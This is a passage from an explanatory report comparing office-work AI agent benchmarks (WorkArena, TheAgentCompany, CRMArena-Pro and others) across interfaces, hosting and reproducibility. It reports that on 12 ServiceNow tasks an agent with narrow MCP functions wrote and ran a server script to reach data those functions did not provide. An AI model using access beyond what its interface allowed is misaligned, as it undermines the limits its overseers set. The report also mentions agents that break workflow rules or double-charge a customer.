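Bechard and colleagues also tested two models without a terminal or files, giving them only a single function that could send any request to the platform's API. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of tasks at $0.15 each, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 79.2% at $0.25. These success rates match the terminal's at a much lower cost. The title's claim that terminal agents suffice is fair for these tasks, but the tasks did not require a terminal. Unrestricted access to the API accounted for nearly all of the gain over MCP functions.

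A terminal may matter more for bigger jobs, because it lets an agent save a large table to a file and filter it there, or update dozens of records with one short program. Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks rarely require this. Most need a handful of requests to one system, so they involve little dependence between applications. The results don't show that a terminal is enough for a job like the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0.

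Some actions can also be done only in the browser. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which it calls impersonation. The terminal agents sent what looked like the right request and received a success response, but nothing changed because the platform keeps this setting in the browser's cookies. With every model, they failed all ten impersonation tasks, while browser agents completed 95%. A drag-and-drop editor for building automatic workflows has no public API, though none of the 729 tasks uses it.

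Giving an agent both a terminal and a browser helped only the stronger of two models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 83.0% of the ServiceNow tasks with both, compared with 79.1% with only the terminal and 77.6% with only the browser. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with both, and it cost almost four times as much as with only the terminal because it used the browser for things like filtering a list.

Bechard and colleagues estimate that Sonnet could reach 89.1% if it always chose the better interface. They count every task that it completed at least once in either the browser or the terminal. But two attempts through the same interface would also succeed on somewhat different tasks, so part of the apparent gain comes from having a second try.

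The terminal also carries a risk, because an agent that can send any request can change any record its account can access. Success rates don't capture this risk, since the graders checked that the requested change existed but did not check for other damage. A separate audit of the agents' requests found few unintended changes. Narrow functions didn't fully limit what agents could reach either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent with MCP functions wrote a script and ran it on the server to get data that none of the functions provided. Bechard and colleagues recommend limiting what the agent's account may do, which works with any interface.

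### Many functions and strict rules

EnterpriseOps-Gym has 512 functions and 1,150 tasks in areas such as customer service, human resources, IT support and email. An expert needs an average of nine steps per task. Malay and colleagues say the large function set imitates the difficulty of searching in a real company, but in the main test the agent receives the functions it needs for each task. A high score is therefore evidence that the agent can use the right functions under company rules, but not that it can find them among the 512.

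The researchers tested a milder version of the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding 5, 10 or 15 unnecessary functions chosen because they looked relevant. The model's score didn't fall in any of the three tests. This suggests that a few distractors may do little harm, but 15 is far fewer than the thousands in TheMCPCompany.

The rules caused more trouble. In one customer-service task, the agent has to attach a help article to a case and email the customer a solution. Both functions it needed were available and working, but the agent labelled the article "resolution", when the policy requires "suggested" for articles found by automated search. It also failed to send the email because it didn't have the customer's address, which it could have found by following the case record to the contact and then to the contact's user account.

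When the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 37.4%. It completed 49.5% of tasks in Drive, 30.7% of tasks that crossed several areas, and 23.8% in IT support. IT support, a single application with strict procedures, was therefore harder for it than working across several applications. The benchmark also has 30 impossible tasks, some of which would break company policy. The best model declined 53.9% of these without leaving unwanted changes behind.

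Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the main weakness. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a human-written plan, its score rose from 16.7% to 55.7% in customer service and from 21.6% to 56.5% in human resources. However, the plans also included explanations of which rules apply and why the steps have to come in a certain order. This spared the agent much of the policy reading, so the gain reflects both better planning and better knowledge of the rules. Even with a plan, the model failed more than 40% of the tasks in each area.

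Newer models do better but are still far from reliable. When Artificial Analysis ran its version in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 51% of the tasks and passed 79% of the individual checks. In early December it was still first, at 51.1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*. Gemini 3.7 Flash was less than a percentage point behind, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was not in the top three. As with other all-or-nothing scores, a failed task may contain only a small error, but a wrong label or an unauthorised change to a personnel record can still cause real trouble.

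### Changing only the interface

A model's knowledge of office work doesn't change with the interface, but its score on the same tasks can change a lot. In Bechard and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of the four models in the browser and second in the terminal. Its lead over Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, was 44 points in the browser, 31 in the terminal and 14 with MCP functions, so an estimate of how much better the larger model is at administrative work depends heavily on the interface used.

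Creating records through forms is the clearest example of a browser problem. On these 50 ServiceNow tasks, the four models averaged 67% in the browser and 89% in the terminal. Repeated runs of the full ServiceNow set varied by only a point or two, so the 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In many of the browser failures, the model evidently knew what belonged in the record, since it could create the same record another way. Those failures therefore don't show that the models lack knowledge of IT support, just as the impersonation tasks don't show that terminal agents fail to understand what it means to act as another user.

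An interface can also make an agent look more capable than it is. GitLab's web pages display how many changes each programmer has made, so a browser agent asked for the top contributor can read the answer from the page, while a terminal agent has to work it out from the project's history. Similarly, the functions supplied in TheMCPCompany showed agents part of how to do the tasks.

Failure through every interface is better evidence of a problem with the work itself than failure through only one. Agents succeeded in 36% of attempts at the dashboard tasks in the browser and 39% in the terminal, so better clicking alone would probably not fix the failures. A faulty grader or missing information could also be responsible, and someone has to read the attempts to find out.

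Most benchmarks test only one interface, so the transcript is the best way to distinguish poor screen control from poor understanding of the task. It can show whether an agent missed the right button, which calls for better screen control, or accurately clicked the wrong one, which calls for better understanding of the task. The same distinction applies to TheAgentCompany's low RocketChat scores. Missed clicks still matter to an employer whose software has no API, but the employer can expect fewer of them as screen control improves, even if the model learns nothing more about the job.

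## Hosted platforms and self-hosted environments

Testers choose the interface, but other parts of a test can change without their involvement. ServiceNow may redesign a page, or an AI company may withdraw the language model that plays the customers. Xu and colleagues wanted benchmarks to be self-hosted so that comparisons between agents would stay constant. How well self-hosting achieves this depends on which parts of the test the testers control.

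### Five parts of reproducibility

A test is *reproducible* if other people can run it again later under the same conditions. Suppose a second team wants to repeat TheAgentCompany's tests, including the task in which the agent collects six project figures from Plane. The team needs:

- *The same starting data*: Plane holds the same issues, so the six correct figures are the same.
- *The same software version*: the Analytics page looks and works as it did before.
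- *The same simulated people*: the same model plays the colleagues, from the same profiles.
- *The same grader*: it awards the same points for the same checkpoints.
- *Access*: anyone who wants to check a result can get everything on this list.

Hosting mostly affects a benchmark's data, software version and access, and has little effect on its grader. For example, τ-bench's database runs on the tester's machine, but Sierra still changed some of the grading criteria.

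Scores can differ even under identical conditions, because the agent's harness also matters. In *WorkArena*, Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on WebArena's websites using BrowserGym, their own browser software. It completed 25.4% of the tasks, compared with 14.4% for the GPT-4 agent in the original WebArena paper. Drouin and colleagues attribute part of the gain to BrowserGym's features.

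### Borrowing a copy of ServiceNow

A ServiceNow *instance* is a separate copy of the platform that runs on ServiceNow's servers and has its own database. Drouin and colleagues built WorkArena on Personal Developer Instances, which ServiceNow lends to developers for free. Testers originally requested an instance and uploaded the benchmark's data to it, according to ServiceNow's *WorkArena benchmark for BrowserGym*.

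The main advantage of a hosted platform such as ServiceNow is realism. More than 7,000 companies used ServiceNow in 2023, and its pages have oddities that an imitation might leave out. For example, the code of a single page can contain 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads) even after basic cleaning, and the incident form starts to require resolution notes when a user marks an incident as resolved.

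Some of the platform's behaviour doesn't show on the page. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a free developer instance, which fills itself with mock data when it starts. The instance has 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 business rules, which change records automatically when certain conditions are met. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee who already has several items. A workflow lowers the employee's security clearance, and a second workflow then takes away equipment that requires the higher clearance, but the agent is told only that its request succeeded.

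On 50 tasks of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal 32% of the time, but only 4% without breaking a rule. When it could also see a log of every database change, these figures rose to 58% and 30%. A simple imitation without workflows would not have revealed this problem. But Gupta and colleagues had experts curate the workflows, so other researchers could probably build similar ones on open-source software.

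Restoring the starting data is difficult on a platform whose code the tester can't see. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) includes an installer that gives every instance the same settings, page layouts and help articles. Each task runs in a new user account, so if one agent hides a column in a list, the next agent still sees that column. The software deletes the account after the task.

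Separate accounts still share a database, however. World of Workflows has clean-up functions that delete each task's records. One request in Gupta and colleagues' examples led to 88 recorded changes across four tables. If a function misses any of them, the next run starts from slightly different data.

Sharing a database is riskier when several agents work at once. In one WorkArena++ task, the agent must delete only the duplicate expenses whose descriptions contain a particular code. An agent that didn't filter by the code could delete records that another agent needed, and the second agent might then fail even if it made no mistakes.

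### Updates and access terms at ServiceNow

ServiceNow decides which versions of its platform are available. An older WorkArena guide, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, includes instructions for testers to choose the Washington release and a warning that its instances would become scarcer once Zurich came out. Even Xanadu, the release after Washington, was due to lose support by mid-2026, according to Stanford University IT's *ServiceNow Upgrade to Zurich Launching Soon*.

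WorkArena has some protection against updates. Each task comes with an *oracle*, a handwritten program that completes the task through the browser. If an update breaks the oracle, the maintainers know that the task may need repair. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from before and after an update may not be comparable. An update can make a page harder for an agent to use without breaking the oracle, and a repair can change the task.

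Access to *WorkArena* has also changed since 2024. As of July 2026, according to the guide on ServiceNow's *WorkArena* page, testers must fill in a form on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and wait for approval before they can use the instances ServiceNow provides for the benchmark. ServiceNow asks for a name, an organisation, a professional email address, a description of the research and a promise not to use the instances for training. Under its terms, ServiceNow monitors use and may limit how fast testers send requests. It may also wipe or withdraw an instance without notice.

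The AI Alliance's *WorkArena* page lists a version of the benchmark that supports running tasks in parallel and still lets testers use their own developer instance. According to ServiceNow's *Understanding PDIs* (2026), the company takes back a developer instance after ten days without use, resets it and gives it to someone else. It doesn't guarantee that one will be available. Customers also can't clone their own ServiceNow instance into a free developer instance, so a firm can't use one to test agents on an exact copy of its set-up.

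These conditions make WorkArena less reproducible, though they are reasonable for a free service and most researchers can probably meet them. Someone who doubts a published score needs ServiceNow's cooperation to check it, and ServiceNow's own researchers publish results on the benchmark.

### Sharing a Salesforce organisation

Salesforce calls a customer's copy of its platform an *org*. *CRMArena* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the Salesforce benchmark, covered customer service. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) added sales and price quotes. It uses two orgs filled with invented data, one with 29,101 records for a company that sells to businesses and one with 54,569 records for a company that sells to consumers.

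Experienced professionals tried tasks in both orgs and rated how realistic the data was. For the business org, 66.7% called it realistic or highly realistic, and for the consumer org, 62.3% did. A vendor's platform provides real screens and functions, but the researchers still have to invent believable customers.

Agents in CRMArena-Pro have one function for structured queries and one for keyword searches. Gupta and colleagues point out that the benchmark's operations are all read-only. All testers can therefore share these orgs and safely run agents in parallel without resets, but the benchmark can't test whether an agent updates a customer's record correctly.

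As of June 2026, the public can no longer use the orgs through a browser because of a Salesforce system update, according to the guide on Salesforce AI Research's *CRMArena* page. Researchers who want browser access must request it by email, but anyone can still connect a program to the orgs with a shared login, for research only. An outsider can therefore repeat a test of an agent that uses function calls, but needs permission to repeat one with a browser agent, even if the tasks and data are identical.

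*SCUBA* (2025), another Salesforce benchmark, has each tester apply for a separate developer org, so that one tester's agents don't change the records another tester is using.

CRMArena-Pro can also run partly on the tester's machine. *CRMWeaver* (2025) trained an agent using an official local copy of the database for structured queries, for stability, but still had to call Salesforce for keyword searches. An update to Salesforce's search could therefore change the results of some tasks but not others.

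### Websites in containers

A *container* packages a program with the files and settings it needs, so that it runs the same way on different machines. WebArena provides a set of websites, including a shop and a discussion forum, in containers that testers can run themselves. Xu and colleagues followed this approach for TheAgentCompany's four internal sites. They also offer the whole environment as a virtual machine image, a file that contains a complete computer system.

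A tester can save a *snapshot*, a copy of the environment at one moment, and return to it after each attempt. If an agent deletes all the company's code, the tester can restore it from the snapshot. Restoring a snapshot is more dependable than running a clean-up function, because the tester doesn't have to know what the agent changed. The software also stays at the same version until someone updates it, and nobody has to approve the tester's account.

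In a self-hosted environment, the tester has to provide the computing power. WorkArena mainly requires a machine that can run a browser, while TheAgentCompany requires one that can run four web applications and the agent's workspace. To run ten agents in parallel without letting them affect each other's data, the tester needs ten copies of the sites, or as many as the tasks in progress require.

Software in a container also becomes outdated. The ownCloud welcome pop-up that stopped OpenHands will appear in every copy of the original environment, even if ownCloud removes it from later versions. This makes agents easier to compare, because they all face the same obstacle. But as offices adopt newer software, the score becomes weaker evidence of how an agent would do there. Updating the containers would solve this, but new scores would no longer be comparable with earlier ones. Unlike ServiceNow's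 users, testers could also keep the old version.

The most serious drawback of self-hosting is the limited choice of software. Xu and colleagues needed programs that anyone could run and copy, which ruled out the commercial products that many offices use. Some abilities, such as finding the right figures and writing a clear summary, should carry over to those products, but skill with particular menus and pages may not. A firm that uses Microsoft Office can learn little from an agent's failures in ownCloud about how the agent would handle Excel.

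Licensing seems to be a bigger obstacle to self-hosting commercial software than technology. Bechard and colleagues, who work at ServiceNow, ran their ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext tests in containers and have published their evaluation environments. If outsiders can run the ServiceNow part without the company's servers, they can have realistic software and full control over resets and versions.

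### Vendor models inside a self-hosted test

Xu and colleagues mark τ-bench as not self-hosted, although its databases and functions run on the tester's machine. This is probably because a vendor's language model usually plays the customer. By that standard, TheAgentCompany would not count as self-hosted either. The table shows where the parts of four benchmarks run.

| Benchmark | Business software | Simulated people | Grader |
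|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | ServiceNow's servers | None | Code that checks the ServiceNow instance |
| CRMArena-Pro | Salesforce's servers | Language model | Code and GPT-4o |
| τ-bench | Tester's machine | Language model, usually a vendor's | Code |
| TheAgentCompany | Tester's machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Code, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 51 tasks |

τ-bench depends on an outside company for one part of the test and TheAgentCompany for two. A "yes" for TheAgentCompany and a "no" for τ-bench is therefore hard to justify. A separate column for each part would be more accurate and would show testers what might change.

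Xu and colleagues chose the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it gave the best results in early trials. They kept it the same for all agents, so the scores in their paper are comparable. Testers can keep copies of the containers but not of the model, because its developer, Anthropic, has never released it for download. Anthropic retired it from its own service in October 2025, a month after the revision that reported the 30.3% record.

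The old scores remain accurate, but they are hard to compare with new ones because a different model now has to play the colleagues and grade some of the work. Simulated colleagues take part in 41 of the 175 tasks, and a model grades 51. Some tasks may be in both groups, so the change affects between 51 and 92 tasks. At least 83 tasks involve neither, and testers can still run those as before. Reporting them separately would allow a fair comparison with the older results.

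Changing the model could have a large effect on the other tasks, as it did when Seshadri and colleagues changed the model playing τ-bench's retail customers. In TheAgentCompany, a new model playing a colleague might give agents more information and raise scores, while a new model used as the grader might grade more strictly and lower them.

A model that grades agents' work is easier to replace than one that plays their simulated colleagues. If researchers have kept the old agents' files and messages, a new model can grade them alongside the work of newer agents. Replacing the colleagues requires running the old agents again, because a different reply might have led an agent to act differently. That is possible only while the old agents' models are also available.

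An open-weight model would avoid the problem, because anyone can download and keep it. Claude may have been the best choice in 2024, but newer open-weight models could probably play these short parts well enough. In T1-BENCH, a small Gemma 4 model already plays the customer.

### A local imitation of customer software

Researchers at Salesforce have also built a benchmark that doesn't need Salesforce's servers. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) has 555 tasks in nine areas of business, with invented records and functions that run without a live vendor system. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the data, so agents can make purchases, issue refunds and damage records without affecting anyone else.

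This lets the benchmark test the changes to records that CRMArena-Pro leaves out. In one attempt, the agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 order. Its reply was acceptable, and it had made the required calls in the right order. But the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155, so the grader failed the attempt. For four agents that Banerjee and colleagues examined, grading only the replies would have raised success rates by about 11 percentage points.

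An imitation includes only the behaviour that its designers think of. Banerjee and colleagues based some tasks on five customer-management applications that practitioners had reviewed, and adapted others from public examples. They confirmed that a reference solution could complete every task from a fresh start. This check shows that the tasks are possible, but not that the imitation behaves like Salesforce. An agent could do well in the imitation and still fail because of a company's hidden workflows.

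CRM-Agent-Bench also depends on language models. GPT-5 mini plays the customer, and another model judges whether the agent's replies contain the required content. The judge's verdict can't override the programs that check actions and records, which limits the harm if someone has to replace the judge model.

Scores can vary between runs even when the data are the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 464 tasks in the run used for the leaderboard and 480 in each of two further runs. This 16-task difference is as large as the gap between first and eighth place on the leaderboard. The two further runs had different outcomes on 30 individual tasks, even though both had 480 passes.

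Gemini 3.8 Flash still came first in all three rounds, and the overall rankings were similar. The benchmark is therefore useful for broad comparisons, but a single run does not reliably rank the leading agents.

### Checking that a rebuilt company is the same

Hua and Lian recorded a *checksum* for every file in PharmaCo, the simulated pharmaceutical company in *WorkWorlds*, to check that each fresh copy matches the original. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice it changes if even one character in the file changes. Before each run, a program recalculates the checksums and compares them with the recorded list.

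To test the method, Hua and Lian rebuilt PharmaCo three times, along with the workspaces of six employees. All the file locations and checksums matched. They then deliberately introduced four errors, such as deleting a document that the agent needed and giving an employee someone else's personal file. The checks detected all four before any agent started work.

Agents can change some of the company's records during a task, so the software logs each change in order, as well as using checksums of the starting files. Researchers can replay the log to check whether the final records are correct and see which action caused a mistake.

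Other benchmarks could adopt these checks with little effort. One of the checks might have caught the τ-bench bug that left out some of the telecom environment's tools when it was rebuilt. A WorkArena tester could check the benchmark's own records in a similar way, but not the ServiceNow code that acts on them.

Matching copies can all contain the same mistake. Two outside experts reviewed the evidence for PharmaCo's 72 grading criteria and found one real gap, which Hua and Lian filled. A checksum could not have detected the gap because every copy lacked the same evidence.

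GPT-5.6 Sol, a vendor's model, judged the criteria that required understanding the text. It agreed with experts on 93.8% of 240 sampled judgements, which is good evidence that it worked in this study. But the model is less certain to remain available than the files, so a later team could rebuild PharmaCo exactly and still have to find a new judge.

### Public tasks and private ones

Publishing a benchmark makes it easier to check, but it also lets models learn the tasks in training. Styles and Miller couldn't tell how much of the improvement on WorkBench came from memorisation. WorkArena has a similar weakness because its public code includes the oracle solutions, although ServiceNow forbids testers to train models on the instances it provides.

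Generating new versions of tasks helps somewhat. In WorkArena++, a number called a *seed* determines details such as names and amounts. Boisvert and colleagues reserve seeds 0 to 9 for evaluation and allow developers to train on the others. A model trained on those seeds can't pass by repeating their answers, but it can learn the procedure. A high score is therefore good evidence that the agent can carry out these workflows, but weaker evidence that it can carry out unfamiliar ones.

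Keeping the tasks private offers stronger protection. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 852 tasks for *EnterpriseClawBench* from requests that employees at an AI start-up made to an agent between March and May 2026. The requests and files contain confidential information, so the researchers published their method and results but not the data.

The tasks come from real demand, which is rare among benchmarks, but they are not an exact sample of it. The researchers started with 5,291 possible tasks and kept about 16%, removing, among others, those that had missing files or depended on the internet. They also rewrote each conversation as a single request. The benchmark therefore probably lacks work that needs a live business system or a follow-up question.

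Outsiders can't investigate surprising results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three harnesses but only 0.458 in a fourth, Hermes. After reading the records of the attempts, Zhong and colleagues concluded that Hermes often blocked the model's actions until someone approved them, so the model sometimes finished without producing a file. That explanation is plausible, but nobody else can test it by changing the approval setting and rerunning the tasks.

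The grading is also hard for outsiders to check, and part of it was poor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the agents' work, and people scored 48 pieces of it for comparison. On text, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the same order. On visual work such as slides, it was −0.26, so the model tended to give higher scores to work that people rated lower. Other researchers can't grade the slides again because the data isn't public, so they can only treat the visual scores with caution.

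Zhong and colleagues offer the method for other companies to apply to their own records. Similar results would suggest that the method works elsewhere, but wouldn't confirm the original scores. Testing a vendor's model on private tasks also exposes them to the vendor, so the company needs an agreement about what the vendor may keep.

A benchmark could combine the two approaches by keeping some tasks hidden and publishing others of the same kind. If a model does much better on the public tasks, it has probably learned them. The owners could publish checksums of the hidden tasks in advance and release those tasks when replacing them. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had altered the test and check its answer key, but only after the scores had been in use for some time.

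Public tasks are better for comparing two harnesses with the same model, because memorisation should help both about equally and other researchers can repeat the work. An employer choosing between models has more reason to worry about memorisation and less need for outsiders to repeat the test. It would probably learn more from a few dozen private tasks, based on its own work and run in a test copy of its software, than from a public leaderboard.
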